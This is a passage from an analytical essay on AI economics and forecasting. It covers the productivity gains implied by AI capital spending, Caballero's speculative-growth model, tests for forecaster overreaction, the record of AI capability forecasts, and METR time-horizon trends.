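Even the moderate scenario is far more optimistic than the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, cited in the paper, that AI will raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. But it is the only one of the three scenarios that comes directly from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent probability because it represents the greatest uncertainty about whether a jump will happen. The upper end of their range therefore reflects this assumption more than anything the companies have revealed.

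For the years after 2030, they estimate a 4 percent chance each year of a jump that multiplies productivity by 2.7. They derive this from the price of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, which traded at about 94 times dividends in May 2026. If investors require an 8 percent return, that price implies long-run dividend growth of about 7 percent a year, which a 4 percent yearly chance of such a jump would produce. The estimate assumes that share prices are right, so it cannot be used as evidence that they are.

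The risk of bankruptcy strengthens the argument somewhat. Wachter and Wachter warn that the five companies could go bankrupt unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. Managers who take such a risk probably believe what they say about AI. But they could still be wrong, and the model assumes that companies can always raise money easily. If managers have overestimated the gain, their investments will lose money, and some companies may fail to pay their debts. Investment would then shrink, and the growth shown in the table would not happen.

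The method must therefore assume that the beliefs it recovers are sound. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that it identifies the gain managers believe has occurred but does not establish that it has. Managers who had extrapolated too far would spend the same $2,452 billion, and the equation would still give 2.7. They also note that their assumption, that one jump makes another seem more likely, fits both careful learning and giving recent events extra weight.

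Competition could also distort the estimate, since the companies may be building for market shares that they cannot all win. To address this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it would be the only survivor. The implied gain ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. Each company therefore needs a large improvement to justify its spending, but the calculation cannot show that any of them will get one. Managers might also be too cautious, or hold back to protect a monopoly, in which case the true gain would be larger than their spending suggests.

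If AI spending reflects real prospects, output should catch up with it. In the model, the AI sector's yearly output rises from about $870 billion before the boom to about $2.3 trillion once the new capital is in place at the end of 2027. If managers have instead extrapolated too far, sales should fall well short of what the investment requires.

A fall in spending would be a poorer test. In the moderate scenario, yearly investment eventually drops to about $440 billion, less than half the 2027 estimate, because companies that have built enough capacity only need to replace what wears out. Chip makers would lose much of their sales even though their customers had judged AI correctly.

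### Optimism that helps pay for the boom

The economist Caballero (2026) argues in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* that high share prices can change AI's prospects, as well as reflect investors' estimates of them. In this account, AI investment expands what the economy can produce and shifts income towards the owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Their extra saving eventually lowers interest rates, which makes it worthwhile to keep a large stock of AI capital.

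The economy can therefore settle in either of two states. In the first, there is little AI capital and less saving, and large investments aren't profitable. In the second, there is a lot of AI capital, and its owners' saving keeps interest rates low enough to sustain it. If investors price shares correctly in the first state, the economy stays there, because those prices don't justify the investment needed to leave it. Temporary overoptimism can move the economy to the second state by raising share prices and the demand for investment. Interest rates rise for a while as the owners of capital put off consumption to fund the investment.

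The outcome depends on how long confidence lasts. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the economy can settle with either $1 trillion or $3 trillion of AI capital, and that the threshold between them is $2 trillion. If confidence fails when AI capital has reached $1.6 trillion, investment largely stops and the capital shrinks back to $1 trillion. If it fails at $2.2 trillion, share prices still fall, but saving is now high enough to support further investment, and the economy can continue towards $3 trillion. People who bought shares at the top lose money in both cases, but in the second the economy keeps the capital and ends up with higher wages and lower interest rates than before.

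Caballero's argument has changed during 2026. In January, Caballero described the high valuations as rational but fragile, lasting only while investors' beliefs stayed coordinated, and warned that a loss of confidence could cause a crash and a reversal. In the revised version, Caballero treats the optimism as a real overvaluation, and a late correction no longer undoes the boom. The argument is now closer to the extrapolation account, since investors who project recent gains too far could supply the temporary optimism that Caballero's argument needs.

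The two still differ on what overpricing does. In the bubble model by Barberis and colleagues, overpricing only moves money between investors, because the asset's final payment is the same whatever they pay for it. In Caballero's account, high prices finance capital that raises later output. Caballero also predicts that real interest rates will rise during the building phase and later settle below where they started. The same fall in share prices is predicted to do far more lasting harm if it comes early. The rise in rates is weak evidence for this account, because any investment boom could cause it.

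AI capital may also be less durable than this argument needs. Britain kept its railways after the investors of the 1840s lost their money, but chips wear out or become obsolete within years. At the rate Wachter and Wachter assume, less than a third of today's equipment would be left after four years without replacement. Buildings and power connections last longer. A late correction would leave the economy with a large stock of AI capital only if companies still found it profitable to keep buying new chips after the optimism had gone, and nobody can directly observe whether the economy has reached the point where they would.

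## Have forecasters of AI capability expected too much or too little?

Most forecasts of AI capability whose target dates have passed were too low, but forecasters may still overreact. Someone can start with a figure that is far too low, raise it too much after every impressive new model and still end up below the result. Economists test for overreaction by looking at what happens after people change their forecasts.

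### How economists test for overreaction

The usual test comes from Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*. It compares forecasters' errors with their latest revisions:

outcome − forecast = a + b × (forecast − previous forecast)

Suppose that in January someone expects the best AI model to score 50 percent on a test by the end of the year. In June, after a new model comes out, they raise that forecast to 60 percent. If the result is 65 percent, the revision was 10 points and the outcome was 5 points above the new forecast. If that happens regularly, b is 0.5 and the person underreacts, since the news justified a rise of 15 points. If the result is usually 55 percent, b is −0.5 and the person overreacts. If b is zero, revisions do not predict errors, as one would expect from someone who uses news well.

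The constant, a, measures a steady tendency to forecast too low or too high. Most of the evidence about AI forecasters concerns this tendency, because researchers usually have one forecast per person and one result. Estimating b requires at least two forecasts of the same outcome.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied the test to the average forecast of groups of professional forecasters. For US inflation, b was about 1.2. When the average forecast rose by 1 point, inflation tended to end up another 1.2 points above the new forecast, so the forecasters had moved less than halfway to the actual figure.

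Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the test on 22 sets of professional forecasts of the US economy and interest rates, for both the group average and individuals. The average forecast underreacted (b was positive) in 17 of the 22 sets, while individuals overreacted (b was negative) in 14. For nominal GDP, b was 0.56 for the average and −0.22 for individuals. But individuals underreacted when they forecast unemployment and short-term interest rates.

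### Why a group can underreact when its members overreact

These results can both hold because forecasters see different information. Suppose each one gets a private clue about how much a quantity will rise, and the clues are so noisy that the actual rise averages only a quarter of what a clue indicates. If forecasters react 50 percent too strongly, about the size of the bias Bordalo and colleagues estimate, each raises their forecast by three-eighths of the rise their clue indicates instead of a quarter.

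A forecaster whose clue suggests a rise of 16 should add 4 to their forecast but adds 6. Over many such occasions, this person's forecasts will be 2 too high on average. If the quantity rises by 8 in a year, some clues will be too high and others too low, but they will average 8, so the average forecast will rise by three-eighths of 8, or 3. The group's forecast will be 5 too low, even though every member has overreacted to their own clue. This happens because nobody saw all the clues, which together would have revealed the answer.

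AI surveys usually report the median answer, so many respondents may have overreacted even if the reported forecast turns out too low. A low median is harder to reconcile with the claim that AI forecasters as a group have overreacted.

The test has weaknesses. Afrouzi and colleagues point out that careless answers can make b negative. If someone accidentally enters a figure that is too high, the revision looks larger and the outcome falls further short of the forecast, which resembles overreaction. Bordalo and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing errors at one horizon with revisions at another, and still found overreaction. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time*, which describes work with the economist Roman Frydman, argues that professionals do not keep making the same errors. If so, an estimate of b from one decade may not hold in the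 next.

### Overreaction when the true persistence is known

Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment with artificial series avoids most of these problems. In the main version, 207 people recruited online saw 40 past values of a random series and then forecast the next values for 40 rounds, earning more for accurate forecasts. The researchers calculated the persistence implied by each group's forecasts and compared it with the true persistence.

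| True persistence | Persistence implied by forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.99 |

If the latest value was 50 above average and true persistence was 0.2, the expected next value was 10 above average, but participants forecast about 31. When persistence was 1, so that changes lasted forever, their forecasts were almost exactly right. Electrical engineering and computer science students at MIT made the same kind of mistake, including those whom the researchers had told what type of series it was. Participants overreacted more in forecasts further ahead, and less when they had to click on the value from ten rounds earlier before answering, which suggests that people normally pay too much attention to the latest value.

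Economists still disagree about what causes overreaction. *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction* (Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo, 2025) describes an experiment designed to compare three explanations: that people trust their own information too much, that they misjudge how long changes persist, and that they give too much weight to outcomes that recent news has made more likely.

For AI, the answer depends on which series a person is forecasting. The record score on a fixed test cannot fall, because a weaker model released later doesn't erase it. The level of the record is therefore very persistent, and people in the experiment forecast such series well. The record's rate of increase is less certain to last. If AI forecasters behave like the participants, their errors should come mainly from projecting an unusually fast year of progress far into the future.

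### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, paid professional forecasters to predict progress on two AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. One was MATH, a collection of problems from mathematics competitions. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best model to get 12.7 percent of the problems right by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20 percent extremely unlikely. The best model got about 50 percent right.

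Some forecasters did better in a second round, for 2023. The best model scored 69.6 percent on MATH, slightly below the middle of Steinhardt's forecast range. The result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, was somewhat above the middle of his range for that test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year. The forecasts of superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, were still too low.

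A larger contest tells much the same story. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results that then occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
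|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These people underestimated progress in AI, but not in technology generally. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less in 2024 than it did, and they expected machines to be capturing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were.

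Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This counts against the view that trend-following is the main problem, because more of it would have helped. But the comparison covers all 38 questions that had come due, and most were unrelated to AI. A rule that assumed no change also beat the individuals, since many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly.

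### The 2025 survey, in which enthusiasts were about right

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen two years of rapid progress, so any tendency to extrapolate too far should have begun to show. The website AI Digest then asked 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and its newsletter, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. They were not typical of the public or of AI experts, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The last column below shows how many of the people who gave an 80 percent range included the right answer in it.

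| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
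| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

The starting values for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include o3, a model that OpenAI announced in December 2024, while people were still answering.

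The median forecast was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. This is what one would expect from people who follow trends competently. The ranges were also sensible for most benchmarks. If the respondents' confidence had been exactly right, about 80 percent of their ranges would have contained each result, though this would vary by question.

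The revenue forecast missed by far the most. Some of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But the median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give only about $22 billion even from the correct starting figure. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. Many respondents wrote that they were extending a trend of doubling or tripling each year, so here following the trend produced a forecast that was too low.

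Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The group's good results may have little to do with skill, because a survey of people who expect fast progress will look accurate when progress is fast. The same people might do badly in a slow year.

The survey also contains something close to a test of overreaction. o3 raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2 percent to about 25 percent. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30 percent too low before o3 appeared and about 10 percent too high afterward. If those are proportions of the final score, which was 40.7 percent, the median forecast rose from about 28 to 45 percent. It rose by about 16 points and ended up 4 points too high, so b would be about −0.25. Epoch AI's analyst also overestimated the score, expecting in May that it would clearly exceed 50 percent,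 and later attributed part of the error to reading too much into o3.

This example covers only one question and one piece of news, and different people answered before and after. OpenAI measured the score of about 25 percent itself, while Epoch AI, whose tests tend to give lower scores, measured the final one. But the example shows how forecasters could overreact to news even when most of their forecasts are too low.

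### What the expert panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a fixed group of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)* (LEAP) describes the project, which tracks what experts and the public expect of AI's capabilities, adoption and effects.

Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, in the fourth wave of its survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how well AI would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert forecast a score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

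The result is less dramatic than it sounds because the set contained only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the post. When the panel answered, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The gap between the 2026 forecast and the result is about three problems. The forecast was still clearly too low, since the question will resolve at 33 percent or higher, but a few lucky solutions could account for a good part of the gap.

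The survey's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, covered time horizons. When it opened, the best 80 percent time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five, was 1.5 hours. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, while superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public expected 3 hours.

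The experts' forecast implies growth from 1.5 hours on April 20 to 3.4 hours on December 31, or one doubling about every 216 days (1.18 doublings in 255 days). METR, which measures time horizons, has found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 but closer to four months for recent models. The forecast therefore matches the long-run trend but is much slower than the recent one. Doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours by December 31.

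METR's doubling times are for the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, whereas the forecast was for 80 percent success. These two lengths may not grow at the same rate. If models came to complete much longer tasks half the time but their reliability improved less, the 80 percent horizon would grow more slowly.

On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The published horizon had doubled in 18 days, though much of that speed reflects when METR published its results. The experts' median would be exactly right only if the best horizon rose by about another 10 percent in the nearly eight months left in the year. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several stronger models, so as of early December the forecast looks too low, but the question stays open until the end of the year.

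In the panel's longer-term forecast, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the 80 percent horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Starting from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, that means one doubling roughly every two and a half to three years. At the pace the experts expected for the rest of 2026, the horizon would pass eight hours in September 2027. Median answers to separate questions need not be consistent, but this gap is large. The experts were expecting a sharp slowdown, which is the opposite of projecting recent gains too far. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which is closer to the trend.

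### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher now at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey and is unusually open about the reasoning behind forecasts. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50 percent time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year. Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), explains that the best model at the time could do tasks of about five hours. The horizon had been doubling slightly less than twice a year, which pointed to a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40.

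In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra decided that 24 hours was much too low and raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. To get from 12 to 100 hours between early February and the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every three and a half months. That is faster than the long-run trend Cotra had started from, and METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. But Cotra was also relying on the fact that AI agents had recently built a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

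Forecasters may never be able to tell whether this revision was too large, because a test can't measure further progress once models solve nearly all of its tasks. METR's tests contained only 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Cotra doubted that METR could create enough longer tasks to measure the best models through the end of the year.

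Cotra had also made ten predictions about particular tasks. Five were tasks that AI would have about an 80 percent chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five were harder ones with about a 20 percent chance. *Planned Obsolescence's Hurtling through 2026 (2026)* gives Cotra's verdicts as of August 13:

| Area | Task given about 80% | Status | Task given about 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
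| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Win at *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not met |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
| Game design | Make a basic two-hour story game | Probably met | Make an excellent long text game | Not met |
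| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Arguably met |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted, but the tally is less one-sided than that suggests. Based on the predicted probabilities, the expected total by December was four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. By mid-August, with four and a half months left, AI had managed three of the easier tasks and arguably one harder one, which is a little ahead of schedule, mostly because of progress in mathematics. Cotra also noted that tasks that are easy to specify, as all of these had to be, are often easier for AI, and that several respected colleagues had called the original predictions too bullish.

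### Forecasts that were too high

AI researchers have a long history of expecting too much. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 he predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Self-driving cars are a more recent case. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in one city in 2025.

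Public predictions about today's AI have often failed too. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), published by the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and found that only one had come true, that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90 percent of code, outsmart any human by the end of 2025 and join the workforce as agents that year. Five predictions chosen for being prominent are a poor sample, but they suggest that people who sell AI or want attention make different errors from people in forecasting contests, who gain nothing by naming an exciting date.

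These failed forecasts were all about practical effects rather than test scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with clear answers, whereas driving a taxi or replacing an employee means coping with rare situations and depends on regulators, customers and trust. Forecasters can therefore underestimate test scores while overestimating practical effects. The AI Digest respondents did overestimate public concern about AI by a factor of three, but they underestimated revenue, which is also a practical effect, by almost half.

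SWE-bench Verified is a milder case of overestimation. Respondents expected a top score of 88 percent, and the best model reached 80.9 percent. Some had reasoned that AI companies train hard for this test, and others that scores tend to climb quickly once they start to rise. Models have since passed 88 percent, so the respondents had expected that score too soon.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, of 413 respondents to the survey, its own staff members Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo came 10th, 16th and 41st. That is a good result for people known for expecting very fast progress. But each did worst, compared with other respondents, on a question where they had expected too much, which was SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and RE-Bench for the other two.

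The same group wrote *AI 2027*, one of the best-known forecasts of rapid progress. It is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and capabilities then surge. When the group's staff compared the scenario with events in the spring of 2026, they judged that progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. In a later update they put it at 70 to 90 percent. By their own estimates, the forecast has so far been too fast, though not by a large margin.

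They have also changed their dates more than once. One milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. When *AI 2027* came out, Eli Lifland's median was 2030 for a slightly more demanding version of this milestone. Around the end of 2025 he moved it to early 2032, and in April 2026 he moved it back to mid-2030. In the same update, Kokotajlo moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group gave rapid progress in AI coding as the main reason for the earlier dates, along with fast-growing revenue.

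These reversals do not by themselves show that forecasters overreact to the latest news. Someone who uses news correctly also reverses direction about half the time, because nobody can predict whether the next news will be good or bad. Some of the changes also came from new forecasting methods. Researchers would need a long run of revisions, and the eventual date, to tell whether the group moves too far.

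### Many questions, one surprise

It is tempting to count the misses and conclude that forecasters are biased. In the tournament, superforecasters gave the four AI results probabilities of 9.3, 7.2, 20.1 and 2.3 percent. If the four had been independent, the chance of all of them happening would have been:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

That is about 3 in 100,000, which would be overwhelming evidence that the probabilities were too low if the results were independent. They were not, because the same improvements in language models raised scores on all four tests, and a forecaster who missed those improvements would be wrong on all four. In the extreme case, where the least likely result never happens without the other three, the chance of all four is the lowest of their probabilities, 2.3 percent. For the experts, the chance is about 0.2 percent if the results were independent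 and 8.6 percent in the extreme case. So the experts' record could be moderately bad luck, and even the superforecasters' record is weaker evidence than the 3 in 100,000 figure suggests.

The same applies across surveys, because Steinhardt's contest, the tournament and the LEAP questions all fall within a single run of rapid progress, and many of the forecasters read the same news. Someone who surveyed home buyers only from 2003 to 2005 would likewise have found their one-year forecasts too low every time, and might have concluded that buyers were too cautious. AI progress has not slowed since these surveys began. A slowdown would be a much better test, because the forecasts of people who extrapolate should then be too high.

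The record is still some evidence that forecasters have not overreacted strongly to each new model. If they had, their forecasts should have started to overshoot after several years of strong progress. The FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified forecasts overshot slightly, but most of the others, including the panel's forecasts from late 2025 and spring 2026, were still too low.

### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

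The value of AI shares and data centers depends on what AI will be able to do years from now, and forecasts that far ahead have no track record. In LEAP's eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI was defined as a commercially available system that beats 90 percent of professionals on nearly all non-physical tasks at no more than five times the cost. If the panel does reach that agreement, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters expected it in 2047.

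These dates are 21 to 24 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people have long tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. If the predicted date stays the same distance away as time passes, forecasters aren't really responding to evidence, and their forecasts can look reasonable for decades before anyone can show that they were wrong.

The panel has come to expect a greater impact from AI. The institute asked it in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These expectations rose after a year of good results, so they are extrapolative in the broad sense.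 It will not be clear until about 2040 whether they rose too much.

Accuracy on short-range forecasts is not much help in judging long-range ones either. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. The record so far also does not rule out the pattern found among home buyers, who were too cautious about the next year and far too hopeful about the next decade.

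### Do share prices move capability forecasts?

The evidence on shares and housing came from comparing people's expectations with past price changes. No study described here makes that comparison for expectations of AI capability. If rising AI share prices make people more confident about AI, and that confidence pushes the prices up further, beliefs about the technology would be part of a bubble. If people respond only to what the models can do, the link between their beliefs and a bubble is much weaker.

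LEAP could supply much of the data. It questions the same people repeatedly, it has now asked some questions twice, and it also asks about the value of AI companies. Researchers could estimate:

change in capability forecast = a + b × recent return on AI shares + c × surprise in recent test results

A positive b would mean that forecasts rise after share prices do, even when test results have been no better than expected. That would not prove the forecasters were making a mistake, because investors may learn of progress before it appears in benchmarks, and a sensible forecaster would then pay attention to prices. The second step would be to check whether the forecasts that rose with share prices later turned out too high.

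An experiment would distinguish these possibilities more clearly. Researchers could adapt the one Armona and colleagues ran on local house prices, showing a random half of a panel how AI shares had performed over the past year and then asking everyone about capability. They could also look at days when AI shares moved because of news about interest rates, which has little to do with how good the models are. If capability forecasts followed those moves too, extrapolation from share prices would be the most likely reason.

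## How far can past trends in AI capability be projected?

Extrapolating past trends has worked fairly well for AI forecasters so far. Whether it keeps working depends on how persistent the rate of progress is, because small changes in pace add up over the years a data center takes to pay for itself.

### From task results to a time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, a research nonprofit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between a few seconds and about 30 hours. For most tasks, they measured length as the average time taken by the skilled professionals who succeeded. Each AI model tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

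Models fail more often on longer tasks, so the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to 50 percent, so a model succeeds half the time on tasks as long as its horizon. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.7 per doubling of task length. Its predicted chance of success is 67 percent on a 30-minute task, 33 percent on a two-hour task and 20 percent on a four-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, is about 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons.

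The 50 percent horizon doubled about every 207 days (with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days) between GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 in 2025, which had one of 110 minutes. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in January 2026, the estimated doubling time was about 196 days for the whole period but about 131 days since 2023.

Following the trend can produce very different forecasts, depending on how much past data a person uses. Over three years, a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 48-fold, while one that doubles every 131 days grows about 330-fold.

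METR's original series ended in May 2026 because its tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page warned, in its entry for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR published a broader set of measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the update included much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When the models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

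### Which curve predicts best

A single doubling time assumes a steady exponential trend. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) checked whether progress has instead sped up by comparing eight curves on four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It used the logarithm of time horizons, so a straight line on that measure means steady doubling.

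A more flexible curve can always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data not used to fit them. For METR's horizons, it fitted each curve to results up to January 2024 and used it to predict later ones. It then added one more AI model to the data and repeated the process. It mainly compared the size of the curves' errors over the six months after each cutoff.

The table adds estimates of the speed-up from a separate analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

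| Measure | What it covers | Did progress speed up? | Estimated change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | Yes | 90% faster from April 2024 |
| METR 50 percent time horizon | Software tasks | Yes | 40% faster from October 2024 |
| Combined math index | Several mathematics benchmarks | Yes | – |
| WeirdML V2 index | Machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools | No | – |

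For the three measures on which progress sped up, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. They started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

Epoch AI attributes the steeper trend to reasoning models because they appeared at about the time it began, in 2024. But in the same months, AI companies also let models use more computing power to answer each question and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for good answers. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes or determine the shape of the trend, because several accelerating curves predicted about equally well on any one measure.

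The exception, WeirdML, suggests that the speed-up may not be general. Programs can check answers in mathematics and coding, which makes those subjects well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check. WeirdML also involves coding, but it allows only five attempts and no tools, and companies have not been training for those conditions. However, WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real speed-up could have gone unnoticed.

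The speed-up also shows how extending a trend can lead to errors. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, calculated that someone who extended the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models, because the trend changed even though they had measured the old one correctly. A slowdown could cause errors in the same way, and a curve that predicts well six months ahead may do badly over five years.

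### The latest index readings

Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The original analysis combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best index score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model of November 2025, scored about 154, so the trend implied a score of about 168 a year later. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it soon afterward.

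That is a rise of 20 points in a year, and puts the best models about five months ahead of the trend. The rise is evidence against a slowdown, but weaker evidence of another speed-up, because Gemini 3 Pro's score could plausibly have been anywhere from about 152 to 158, and if it was 158, the rise was only slightly faster than before.

### Few long tasks and wide intervals

Many people have drawn large conclusions from small differences on METR's chart. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that the best models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, but METR's data contained only 14 tasks of that length. Succeeding at one or two more of those tasks could therefore change a model's measured horizon substantially.

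A few tasks can change a model's estimated 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it is expected to complete half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was estimated at 59 minutes, even though it completed about 60 percent of the tasks that took people one to two hours. Its failure on all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range lowered the estimate. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, which Anthropic may have avoided training for on safety grounds. A company that did train for such contests could raise its model's horizon without making the model much better at anything else.

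A co-author of the METR paper replied that the small number and narrow range of tasks was near the top of a list of reasons people overrate the measure. METR's intervals are also very wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Longer tasks have made this worse, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that their lengths are more often guessed than measured.

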